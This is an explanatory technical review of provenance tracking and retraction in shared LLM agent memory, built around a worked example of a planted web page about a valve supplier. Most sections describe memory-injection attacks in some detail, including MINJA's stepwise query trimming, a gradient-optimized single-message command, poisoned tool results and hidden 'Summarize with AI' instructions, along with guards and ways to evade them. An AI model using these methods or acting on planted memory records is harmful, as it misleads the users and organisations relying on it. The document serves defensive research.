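# Provenance tracking and retraction of contaminated claims in shared agent memory

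## What shared agent memory is, and what it means to retract a claim

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a task, picks an action such as a web search or a database call, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. The model retains nothing between calls, so software has to store anything the agent needs later outside the model and put it back into the prompt. *Agent memory*, a practitioners' guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, defines agent memory as information or execution state that outlasts a single model call and can be used by the agent later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer prompt is no substitute for memory, because nothing in a prompt carries over to the next session by itself.

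Shared memory is a store that several agents write to and read from. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose update to a billing record changes a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard and a compliance audit trail. The downstream agents never saw the customer. They take the record as given, and if it is false, their own conclusions carry the error. Retraction means withdrawing a false claim together with anything that has no support without it.

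### The memory cycle

An agent's memory works in four steps: write, consolidate, retrieve, act.

In the write step, an agent puts a record (one item with its text and metadata) into the store. Lin and colleagues list several occasions for this: a user tells the agent to remember something, the agent summarizes a conversation, it notes something it observed on a web page or in a tool's output, or another agent passes something on. Often the model decides what to store. In Mem0, an open-source memory layer, a model chooses whether to add, update or delete a fact, or do nothing.

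Consolidation is the step in which a model rewrites raw records into shorter summaries, profiles or lessons. It saves space and money but loses information. AAIF notes that a detail the summary omits may be inaccessible afterwards, and that a mistaken conclusion can remain in the summary when the material behind it is no longer visible.

To retrieve records, software searches the store for those relevant to the current task and copies them into the prompt. Most systems search by embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The agent then reasons over the retrieved records, answers, calls tools, and usually writes something new.

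Retraction is hard because new memories draw on old ones, which drew on older ones. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how this happens in Mem0. When new messages arrive, the software retrieves related memories and shows them to the model alongside the messages before the model writes new memories. When Ameur and colleagues ran a model over LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations, it produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversational turns, about one for every three turns.

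### Four kinds of store

A vector store holds pieces of text with their embeddings and returns the pieces closest to a query. Closeness in meaning is a poor indicator of whether a record is current or where it came from, and an outdated statement can match a query as well as its replacement does. Designers can add metadata such as date, owner or status to filter the results, but similarity search does not require it.

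Knowledge graphs break text into entities and relations, for example a firm, a delivery time, and the link between them. This suits facts that change. Graphiti, a graph-based memory system, records when a relation held, so an agent can look up who ran a team last spring as well as who runs it now. However, AAIF cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti versions its relations but can overwrite an entity's attributes, which would leave gaps in the history. Software that builds the graph also has to determine whether two names refer to the same firm and whether two sentences express the same relation, and merge those that do. A single link may then represent statements from quite different sources.

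The blackboard is the oldest design. Researchers proposed it in the 1980s, modeling it on experts who gather around a board and add partial solutions until they settle on an answer. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt it with language models. A control unit reads the board and picks the agents for each round, and each chosen agent takes the entire board as its prompt and writes its output back. The agents have no separate memories and no other channel, though the board has private areas where some of them can debate a contradiction. Much of what a blackboard holds is provisional. *ARIADNE* (2026) lists hypotheses, constraints and partial results. In practice the board is often just a shared dictionary, database or structured document. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes an author's name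 with each write and resolves conflicts by keeping the entry with the higher confidence, regardless of where either entry came from. Errors are awkward to trace in Han and Zhang's design because each agent reads everything, so a new message could in principle depend on any earlier one.

Shared files are the simplest option. Coding agents read repository instructions from a file named AGENTS.md, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads instructions written by people and adds its own notes. People can open such files, correct them and put them under version control. But over time, current guidance, old decisions, debugging notes and guesses pile up together. AAIF warns that an agent's guess can gain more authority than it should have when it sits beside rules that the maintainers approved.

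Real systems mix these designs, and sharing adds problems that none of the designs solves on its own. When many agents write at once, the store inherits the anomalies of replicated databases, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). Margalit and colleagues therefore treat a write as having five parts: the agent that wrote it, the content, the scope (who may see it), the time, and the provenance. Scope can range from a single agent to a team or a whole organization, with a separate class for records under special restrictions. Provenance is the recorded origin of a record: which agent wrote it, from which inputs, and by which steps. Margalit and colleagues call it "provenance collapse" when nobody can trace a retrieved record to its origin.

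### The Kestrel example

Suppose a company buys valves using four agents that share one memory. A research agent reads the web and public registers, a logistics agent queries suppliers' systems, an analyst agent draws conclusions, and a purchasing agent places orders. Someone has planted a web page with a false statement about a supplier, Kestrel Valves. This is one form of memory injection, an attack that gets a false or malicious record stored so that it influences later behaviour.

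| Item | Agent | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | research | "Kestrel Valves passed its safety audit" | the planted web page |
| m2 | logistics | "Kestrel delivers in 9 days" | the supplier's interface |
| m3 | analyst | "Kestrel is safe and fast" | m1 and m2 |
| m4 | research | "Kestrel is on the national register of certified makers" | the register |
| m5 | analyst | "Kestrel may bid" | m1 or m4 |
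| m6 | analyst | "prefer Kestrel" | m3 |
| a1 | purchasing | places an order with Kestrel | m6 |

Each agent here acts reasonably. The analyst combines a record about safety with one about speed, and the purchasing agent finds a clear recommendation from a colleague and follows it.

### Roots, descendants and the derivation graph

The derivation graph has a directed edge from each record to every record, answer or action produced from it. In the example, the edges run from m1 and m2 to m3, from m1 and m4 to m5, from m3 to m6, and from m6 to a1. A root is the record or input where a contamination began. Strictly, that is the planted page, but m1 can serve as the root in the store because it is the first item the company can act on. A descendant is anything reachable from the root by following edges.

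Ameur and colleagues give the same idea a compact form. They divide memory into source objects, which the agent received, and derived objects, which it wrote from earlier ones. The earlier ones are the parents of the new object. Since parents always come first, the graph has no cycles. If Anc(o) is the set of all ancestors of an object o, then the closure of a set Φ of objects is

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅},

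that is, Φ itself plus everything with an ancestor in Φ. Their graph covers memory only. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, extend theirs to claims, plans, tool calls and answers, which the Kestrel case requires because the costliest item in it is an order. With actions included, Cl({m1}) = {m1, m3, m5, m6, a1}. Neither m2 nor m4 belongs to it.

A memory entry is not a descendant of another just because it was stored later. If the logistics agent stored m2 a minute after the research agent stored m1, the timing alone does not create an edge between them. Wang and colleagues likewise do not count order alone as a link when they trace contamination.

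What produced a conclusion can differ from what justifies it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent traces by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes derivation (the new content transforms the old), causal dependence (the step would have gone differently without the input) and support (the evidence warrants the claim). A false memory can cause an action without supporting it, as m1 does with a1. A record can also have support from outside its contaminated ancestry. m5 descends from m1, but the table also lists m4 as a ground for it, and m4 came from the register and has no link to the planted page. Evidence that does not trace back to the contaminated root is called independent support. Because a descendant may have such support, its descent makes it a candidate for withdrawal but does not settle whether to withdraw it.

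### Deleting, rolling back, retracting

Suppose the company learns that the page was planted, and an operator deletes m1. The store drops one row and one embedding. Record m3 has its own text and embedding, so a query about safe suppliers still returns it. A search for the word "audit" would find neither m3 nor m6, since the analyst wrote "safe" in m3 and only "prefer" in m6. The purchasing agent never read m1. It read m6, which is unchanged, so it would place the same order again. The original order, a1, is in the supplier's system, so no operation on the company's memory can change it. The deletion also does some harm, because it removes the one record that would show a reviewer why the analyst called Kestrel safe.

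Experiments support this, with some reservations. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a small model of 1.5 billion parameters write the memory. In 14 cases the model copied the exact secret into a derived memory, and deleting the original message would have left all those copies in place. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that writes short pieces of advice, called skills, after each round of tasks and reads them in later rounds. Its success rate on 50 command-line tasks peaked at 62.3% and then fell to 50.0% as harmful skills accumulated. Removing the eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 of the lost 12.3 points, and removing their descendants as well recovered 6.7. One would expect the second figure to be larger from the derivation graph, but the sizes of both deserve little weight because the confidence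 intervals with 50 tasks are about 30 points wide, and because skills are advice, which may spread differently from facts. The larger recovery also depended on a complete record of which skills the agent had in view when it wrote each new one, and Shang and colleagues say that existing skill libraries do not keep such a record.

Wang and colleagues compared repair methods on 150 cases they built in shopping, travel and customer support, in which a faulty memory had already led to a wrong answer. They told each method which memories were faulty. Deleting the memories that the agent had retrieved led to a correct new answer in 34.0% of cases. Emptying the whole memory did so in 40.7%, but it also deleted every sound record. Their own method, which follows dependencies and reruns the affected steps, reached 85.3% and kept all the sound records. Most of that advantage must come from the rerunning,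 because 141 of the 143 derived memories in these cases had other support and the method withdrew none of them. The experiment leaves long chains of derived records, like the one from m1 to m6, largely untested.

Rollback returns the whole store to an earlier saved state. It needs no derivation graph, only a snapshot from before the contamination and someone who knows when that was. If the research agent stored m1 first, a rollback to the moment before removes m3 and m6, and it also removes the true delivery time in m2 and the register entry in m4. Old snapshots raise a further problem, since they may contain material that users have since asked the company to erase. Lin and colleagues build this into their definition:

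L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀)).

Here M_t is the memory at the present time t, t₀ is the snapshot time, L selects the part of memory in live use, and P_t applies today's deletions and access rules to the old state. The rollback leaves the audit history unchanged. Wang and colleagues call their own method "rollback repair", though it works on selected items rather than the whole store. They state that it cannot undo an irreversible effect outside the agent's own state. For a1, the company would need a compensating action, such as cancelling the order.

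Retracting a claim also involves the records derived from it. Retracting m1 means using the derivation graph to find the candidates m3, m5, m6 and a1, then checking whether anything still supports each one. A record that has lost its support need not be deleted. An operator can quarantine it, which keeps it for audit but hides it from retrieval, and can use replay, which reruns earlier steps on cleaned inputs, to regenerate what the agents still need. Similarly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use "invalidation" to mean marking a record as unusable while keeping it. In the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, the word means the end of an item's existence.

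Privacy law and user requests call for a different operation, erasure, which makes content unreadable even to someone who later steals the disks. Ordinary deletion does not achieve this. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Their remedy erases every memory that the model wrote with the forgotten item in its prompt, whether or not the item contributed anything. Under that rule, erasing m1 would also erase m5 if m1 was in the prompt when the analyst wrote m5. Retraction takes longer because it requires working out how well m4 supports m5 on its own. Truth-maintenance systems, which are programs that store each belief with the reasons for it, address that kind of question.

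## How false claims enter shared memory and spread

The attacker in the Kestrel example needed no access to the company's memory, because the research agent read a planted web page and wrote m1 itself. Other attacks differ mainly in how much access the attacker needs. The early published attacks required permission to write to the database, while later ones require only a user account or one document that an agent will read.

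Whatever the route, an injection succeeds only if the store keeps the malicious record, a later search returns it, and the model acts on it. Researchers report a rate for each stage. The injection success rate is roughly the share of attempts that leave the intended record in memory, though papers define it in slightly different ways. The retrieval success rate is the share of later queries for which the search returns the record. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker intended. An attack can succeed often at one stage and rarely at the next, so it matters which rate a paper's main figure refers to.

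### Writing directly into the store

AgentPoison, an attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, assumes the most access. The attacker adds records to the agent's memory or knowledge base. Each record pairs a trigger string with a harmful output. The attacker optimizes the trigger so that any query containing it closely matches the planted records. The search then returns those records, and the model imitates them.

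This attack is hard to carry out. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an outsider usually cannot write to the store or put a trigger into someone else's query. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *InjecMEM* that the trigger suits one fixed embedding model and one static database, whereas an agent's memory changes with every session.

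It is more plausible that an attacker has write access when several agents share a store, because every agent has it, and so does anyone who takes one over. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentPoison to a group of eight agents, three of them under the attacker's control. By the third round, between 35% and 69% of the honest agents' outputs, depending on the model, had drawn on poisoned memory and failed the task. These figures measure damage, not how often the agents did the specific thing the attacker wanted.

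### Injection by ordinary queries

Dong and colleagues designed MINJA, an attack that requires only a user account. It targets agents that keep a log shared by all users. Each record holds a user's query and the reasoning steps the agent took, and the agent retrieves the most similar records as worked examples for a new query. The attacker picks a victim term, such as one patient's ID, and a target term, such as another patient's ID. The attacker wants the agent to look up the second patient's prescription when someone asks about the first patient's.

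The obstacle is that the agent writes its own reasoning, so the attacker cannot put the wrong steps into the log. MINJA gets around this gradually:

1. The attacker sends a normal query about the victim and appends a text claiming that the victim's data now sits under the target's ID.
2. The agent accepts the claim, opens its reasoning by restating it, and continues with the target's data. The log keeps the query and the reasoning.
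3. The attacker sends the query again with a piece of the appended text cut off. The search now returns the earlier record as an example, so the agent needs less prompting to make the same false link.
4. After four or five cuts, none of the appended text remains. The log now holds an ordinary query about the victim, followed by reasoning about somebody else.

A later search returns this record precisely because its query looks like what an innocent user would ask.

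Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with nine pairs of terms in each setting. On average, 98.2% of injections succeeded, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim triggered the wrong reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for an agent working on the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for a shopping agent. Queries that did not mention the victim mostly worked as before, which makes the attack hard to notice. Two of the agents stored every record. The third stored a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, but the attacker is the user during the injection.

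Screening queries did not help much. A GPT-4o filter with instructions written for this attack caught 131 of 135 malicious queries to the MIMIC-III agent but none of the 135 to the shopping agent. With general instructions, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital queries.

### How far MINJA's figures hold

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) objected that these memories were nearly empty when the attack began, while a hospital's would be full. They reran MINJA on a health-records agent, with 50 variants of the appended text. When the memory started empty, the attack worked in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and in about 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When it started with six correct records, two of them about the victim, the success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to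 zero with Llama. Llama still accepted nearly all the injections, but it followed the correct examples when it answered.

Retrieving ten records per query instead of three raised the attack success rate to 38% and 27%, presumably because the prompt then included the malicious records along with the good ones. Sending four malicious queries instead of two made no clear difference.

The drop is large, but the rerun also used a weaker attack. It covered one pair of patients and sent two malicious queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used fifteen per pair and shortened each several times. In Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' example, both stored queries still contain the redirecting text. Their agent also compared queries by edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another), which penalizes extra text, while Dong and colleagues' agents used embeddings.

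Dong and colleagues had varied the number of innocent queries from 25 to 100. With more of them, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III and from 95.6% to 88.9% on a second hospital database, and it hardly changed for the shopping agent. None of these queries mentioned the victim, whereas two of the six records in the rerun did, and this is probably the more important difference. A correct record about the same patient competes with the false one for a place in the prompt and contradicts it if both are included. A record about something else doesn't contradict the false one and usually doesn't compete with it either. On MIMIC-III, however, Dong and colleagues note that the queries are short and similar across patients, so even records about other patients compete.

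If this is right, 76.8% is a fair estimate for subjects with few records in memory but much too high for subjects with many. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect a system with millions of records to be very hard to attack. Six records cannot establish that, and records about other patients may not help. In the Kestrel case, the company would be most exposed when dealing with a new supplier.

The same study tested a defence in which a model gives each candidate record a trust score and the store admits only records with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the store rejected all 23 candidates, including the good ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it admitted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. The judges mostly rated how plausible a text sounded, and a well-made false claim sounds plausible. The text's source would have been better evidence of whether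 to trust it.

### A single interaction

MINJA takes many queries. Tian and colleagues reduced this to a single message, sent by an attacker who can neither read nor edit the memory. But the attacker needs the weights of the agent's language model, because the method uses the model's gradients to design the message.

The memory system stores the message together with the agent's reply. The message has two parts. The first, the anchor, is a long passage full of words typical of some topic, such as health. It gets the memory system to file the record under that topic, and it makes later questions about the topic match. The second part is a short command that pushes the model towards a fixed output. Since the attacker cannot know which other memories will surround the record in a future prompt, Tian and colleagues search for a command c that works on average over many simulated prompts. They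 minimize

L(c) = E₍ᵢ,ₚ₎[ −log P(y* | Cᵢ,ₚ(c)) ],

where y* is the output the attacker wants and Cᵢ,ₚ(c) is the i-th simulated prompt with the command inserted at position p. The averaging turned out to be essential. Three older methods that expect the command to sit in a more or less fixed prompt never succeeded in this setting.

Tian and colleagues tested the attack on two memory systems. On MemoryOS, which groups conversations by topic, the search returned the malicious record for 46.5% of questions on the topic. When it did, the model produced the attacker's output 76.6% of the time, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, the retrieval rate was 37.2%, and the model produced the attacker's output in 48.6% of those cases, for an overall rate of 18.1%. Retrieval became less likely as other conversations accumulated. On MemoryOS, the rate was 61.4% for the first question after the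 injection and 35.4% over the first fifty.

How serious this is depends on the model. A command built for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, had no effect on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. But a command optimized on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions together succeeded in 64.2% of retrievals on the 14-billion version, which was not used in the optimization. Commands for three different model families, placed one after another in the same message, worked on all three. A company that runs a popular open-weight model, or a fine-tuned copy of one, is therefore exposed. The results give much less reason to worry about models whose weights are secret. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that store the original wording, so heavy rewriting before storage might well break the command.

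In one variant of the attack, the attacker never talks to the agent. A compromised tool returns an email containing the same kind of text, and the agent logs it in memory. Repairing the tool afterwards does not remove the record.

### Content the agent reads and stores by itself

This is how the false audit claim reached m1, and it requires the least from the attacker. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for it. The attacker only adds text to one result that a tool returns to the agent, such as an email or a document. The agent then works through a series of ordinary tasks. Each task starts with a fresh prompt, so the planted text can reach a later task only through memory. The text might misstate a user's preference so that the agent sends copies of outgoing invoices to a stranger. If the memory system stores this as a preference, any search related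 to invoices is likely to return it.

The table gives results for five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. A run counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. For the "refined text" column, a second model repeatedly rewrote the planted text using the results of trial runs.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Later tasks that retrieve it | Runs affected | Runs affected, refined text | Runs affected, long prior history |
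|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the planted text, whether in full, in part or paraphrased. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this extraction sometimes drops the planted text. Graphiti stores whole episodes but loses the text during search, which returns short statements about relations. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored episode contained the planted text word for word, but the search results omitted it.

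Even when the search returned the text, the agent usually ignored it. About a quarter of retrievals led to the attacker's result with the unrefined version, and about one in seven did with Mem0. The attack worked in 8% to 21% of all later tasks, counting tasks rather than runs.

For the last column, Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Those runs also mixed tasks from several domains, so the column is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, retrieval and later effects were both lower for every system than in runs with the same mix of tasks and no prior history. A fuller memory weakens the attack, as with MINJA, but does not reliably stop it, since nearly half of the Memora runs were still affected at least once.

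Companies already try to plant claims in the memory of the public's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons carry hidden instructions in the link. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with those instructions in its prompt, directing it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it does not establish how many assistants stored anything. The targets were individual users' assistants, whose memory no other agent reads. The attempts still closely resemble m1 in content, because a business plants a favourable claim about itself where an agent will take it for a fact. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* adds that such an entry can affect later conversations on unrelated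 subjects.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten risks for agentic applications, as ASI06. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the entry as covering false knowledge that takes effect across sessions or agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the entry, cites Cisco's research on MemoryTrap, a flaw through which a routine developer workflow could plant a lasting injection in Claude Code.

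### From one record to several

A malicious record in the store can do harm in two ways, and Yang and colleagues measured both. They identified the original malicious entries by comparing the memory just before and just after the poisoned session. Persistence means that a later search returns one of these entries, which are roots in the derivation graph. Propagation means that a later session has written the planted text into a new entry or a previously clean one, and a search returns that entry, which is a descendant in the graph.

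The benchmark excludes retrieved memories from what each session saves, so their text cannot spread by being copied directly. It can spread only through what the agent does or writes, or when the memory system merges entries. For example, if the agent retrieves the false preference and sends a copy of an invoice to the stranger, the session log records that action. The next search can then return both the instruction and a record of the agent following it, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the combination looks like established practice.

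With the unrefined text, new or altered entries were present in 18% (Graphiti) to 40% (A-MEM) of the tasks that retrieved the planted text. With the refined text, the range was 37% (Graphiti) to 63% (A-MEM). In all of these tasks, deleting the original entry at that point would have left a copy in the prompt. Tasks that retrieved only the new entries were rarer, between 1% and 8% with the unrefined text, so the original was usually retrieved alongside its copies. The benchmark follows one agent through a series of tasks, but the agent carries only the memory from one task to the next, so a second agent reading the same store would be in much the same position.

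Contamination can pass into new entries that don't look like the original. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions, varying only whether the first agent to reply was hostile or neutral. Later agents read a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold. Every summary scored below the threshold, yet agents that read summaries of hostile discussions wrote replies averaging 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the neutral case. When agents read only the summary, the difference was still 0.097.

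Filtering worked better before summarizing than after it. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that a difference of 0.086 remained when they rewrote finished summaries that scored too high, but it fell below 0.001 when they removed or rewrote toxic messages before the model summarized them. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, since with Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only about 0.015 even before filtering. The experiment also tested hostility rather than false claims, and a tone may survive summarizing in ways that a fact does not. Still, it suggests that filtering stored summaries can miss what filtering incoming messages would catch. This is relevant to the loss of origin through rewriting, which is covered in a later section.

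### From a private store to a shared one

In many systems each agent has private notes as well as access to a shared store, and the software can promote a record from one to the other. Xiong and colleagues argue that this creates a second network alongside the messages the agents send each other. They call its connections memory links. A link arises whenever a record moves from one place to another, and they write it as

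e = (u, v, m, a, t),

where u is the source, v the destination, m the record, a the operation (write, retrieve, promote, reuse or update) and t the round. A chain of such links can join two agents who have never exchanged a message. Suppose the research agent had first kept m1 in its private notes, and the software had promoted it to the shared store after a task went well. The purchasing agent could retrieve it weeks later. A monitor that reads the agents' messages would have nothing to flag, and the bad order might well pass for an ordinary mistake by the model.

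Xiong and colleagues tested this with eight agents, three of them hostile, over three rounds and 200 tasks per run. In the table, an output is damaged if an honest agent retrieved poisoned memory and failed its task in the last round. A task is solved if enough of the agents' outputs were correct. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3.5-122B and then for Gemma-4-31B. The first three attacks target memory directly, and the last two begin as an injected prompt or tool result.

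| Attack (task set) | Damaged outputs, no guard | Damaged outputs, with guard | Tasks solved, no guard | Tasks solved, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA (MMLU) | 51.4% / 75.1% | 0.3% / 5.8% | 46.7% / 22.0% | 89.5% / 56.2% |
| MemoryGraft (LongMemEval) | 38.2% / 67.8% | 0.9% / 0.7% | 54.0% / 38.2% | 74.3% / 42.3% |
| AgentPoison (AppWorld) | 34.7% / 68.8% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 42.5% / 24.1% | 99.8% / 95.3% |
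| PromptInject (CSQA) | 37.7% / 28.7% | 23.6% / 21.8% | 68.3% / 75.1% | 79.5% / 78.7% |
| ToolAttack (InjectAgent) | 20.6% / 84.4% | 4.9% / 56.1% | 79.8% / 14.8% | 98.3% / 33.3% |

Xiong and colleagues also tested six existing guards that monitor agents' messages and behaviour. If poison spreads through memory links, these guards should miss much of it, but the results were mixed. Against MINJA, damage stayed between 74% and 88% with Gemma, while the same guards cut it from 51% to 11% or less with Qwen.

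Their own guard, MAPLE-Guard, checks a record at four points: when an agent writes it, when a search retrieves it, when the software promotes it, and when another agent reads it from the shared store. The first three checks use a risk score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of eight signals such as suspicious phrases and statements that the record is already verified. The record's source and its history of handovers make up 44% of the weight. The guard is strictest about sharing, so a score of 0.34 blocks promotion, while retrieval allows records scoring below 0.48 unless another rule applies.

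That strictness seems justified. On LongMemEval, removing the promotion check did more harm than removing any other check. Tasks solved fell from 73.6% to 60.0%, and damaged outputs rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. On AppWorld with Gemma, a version that checked records only at retrieval solved 65.0% of tasks, with 21.6% of outputs damaged, while the full guard solved 88.4%, with 0.1% damaged.

The best figures in the table probably overstate what the guard would achieve in use. It adjusts a record's trust level according to whether the tasks that used the record succeeded, and in these tests that information came from the benchmark's answer key. A company deciding whether to buy from Kestrel has no answer key. Without that feedback, the AppWorld results worsened to 67.7% of tasks solved and 16.3% of outputs damaged. In the CSQA test, part of the risk information came from knowing which agents were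 hostile. The attackers did not know how the guard worked, and much of the score depends on fixed lists of phrases that an informed attacker could avoid.

The benefit also shrank in larger groups. The guard reduced damaged outputs only from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. PIGuard, a detector of injected instructions that Xiong and colleagues applied to retrieved text, did clearly better against the tool attack on Gemma, with 32.3% of outputs damaged instead of 56.1%. Gemma solved 69.6% of LongMemEval tasks with both guards, more than with either alone.

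MAPLE-Guard also relies on the store having accurate metadata about which agent wrote each record and what the record derives from. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged metadata could get past MAPLE-Guard.

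## Recording where each claim came from

A guard that judges records by their origin needs metadata that software saved when the agent wrote each record, because it can rarely tell from the text alone where a claim came from. Many designs save too little of this metadata. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that 153 cover provenance, but mostly as static logs. Such a log might show that the analyst wrote m3 on Tuesday, but to retract m1, the company has to know that m3 came from m1 and m2.

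### What to store with each record

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) defines a record format for agent memory that covers most of the fields below. A survey of agent traces by Wang, Zhang and colleagues adds a field for the transformation, and *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one for the model that wrote the record. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text and that changes if the text changes.

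| Field | Value for m3 | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | m3, first version | Other records can point to this exact text, even after an edit |
| Writing agent | analyst | If an attacker takes over an agent, the company can list everything it wrote |
| Source | none of its own (for m1, the page's address and a hash of its text) | Reviewers can see whether two records rest on the same page |
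| Parents | m1 and m2, with their versions | Software can follow a contamination from the root to its descendants, or from a bad order back to the root |
| Transformation | conclusion from two records | Reviewers can tell a copied statement from an inference |
| Time | when the analyst wrote it | Operators can pick a snapshot from before the contamination |
| Model version | the model's name and release | Software can rerun the step, and operators can recheck old records after changing models |
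| Prompt hash | fingerprint of everything the model read | Software can confirm that a rebuilt prompt matches the original |

The source field matters most when judging whether support is independent. If m1 and m4 both came from the same press release, m4 would give m5 no independent support, and a reader couldn't tell this from the wording of the two records.

Parents have to point to versions because agents edit records. If the logistics agent changes m2 from 9 days to 12, a link that leads only to "m2" now leads to a text the analyst never read. Lin and colleagues include this in a formal requirement that they call provenance visibility:

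PV(M_t) := ∀m ∈ M_t, Queryable(m) ∧ LineageComplete(m).

Every record m in the memory M_t must have a provenance entry that an auditor can look up. The entry must identify the original writes and all parent versions. Lin and colleagues would test completeness by comparing the entries with a trace from a controlled run. An entry doesn't have to keep a deleted source's text, so an erasure request need not destroy the provenance graph.

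The model version matters less often than the other fields. When Xu and colleagues switched a memory to a new model, at least 97% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 were values computed from a user's own definition, such as who counts as an important contact. If the model version is recorded, an operator could recheck just those items after an upgrade.

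A record's history continues after the write. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give a checklist for the whole of it, including messages between agents:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Write | source, time, writer, evidence, confidence, policy in force |
| Update | previous version, source and reason of the update, conflicts, whether the old version is now invalid |
| Retrieval | query, records returned, their ranking, context of reuse, what used them afterwards |
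| Deletion or invalidation | what prompted it, the evidence against the record, affected claims and actions, recovery steps |
| Message between agents | sender, receiver, roles, content, cited evidence, delegated task, whether anyone verified it |
| Failure involving several agents | responsible agent and step, type of error, the message that spread it, how the run would have gone otherwise |

The retrieval row is the easiest to omit, because a search changes nothing in the store. But when the purchasing agent ordered from Kestrel, it only read m6 and called a supplier's system; it wrote no record. Without a log of that retrieval, the graph would end at m6, and nobody could trace it to the order.

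Some entries in the checklist, such as the time of a write, are facts that software observes. Others, such as confidence and the responsible agent, are judgments, and storing them in a database column makes them look more certain than they are.

### Citing what the model used, or logging what it saw

The parents field is the hardest to fill in. When the analyst writes m3, its prompt may contain m1, m2, a dozen other records and the day's messages. The company needs a rule for which of these count as parents.

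One method is to ask the model to list what it relied on when it writes a record. These lists are short, and they come closer to the reasons for a claim than any log does. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent that noted the basis for each verdict was nearly as safe as one that checked everything, and it made 37% fewer verification calls in the main setting. This result holds only to the extent that the agent records its reasons.

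Wang, Zhang and colleagues doubt that agents reliably record where their claims came from. They sort provenance links by how they are created. The runtime emits "instrumented" links, a model or person assigns "inferred" links afterwards, and the agent itself reports "declared" links. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

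Xu and colleagues measured how well citations identify which items in a memory need updating. Their memory held 48 items about a synthetic person, derived from a year of mail, calendar entries and other records. The model cited up to six records for each item. An item was derived again whenever anything changed in a group of records, such as a message thread, that contained one of its cited records. After ordinary revisions, this method missed 16.9% of the items whose correct value had changed. After the person redefined terms such as "important contact", it missed 32.4%.

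Most of these misses involved records that became relevant only after the model had written the item, so the model couldn't have cited them, and a log of its inputs would have missed them too. In the deletion test, which was the closest to a retraction, citations raised the share of correct answers on affected items by 42.5 percentage points compared with a memory that tracked nothing, because the model had usually cited the deleted record. But most of the affected items came from a single record, and nobody was trying to mislead the model.

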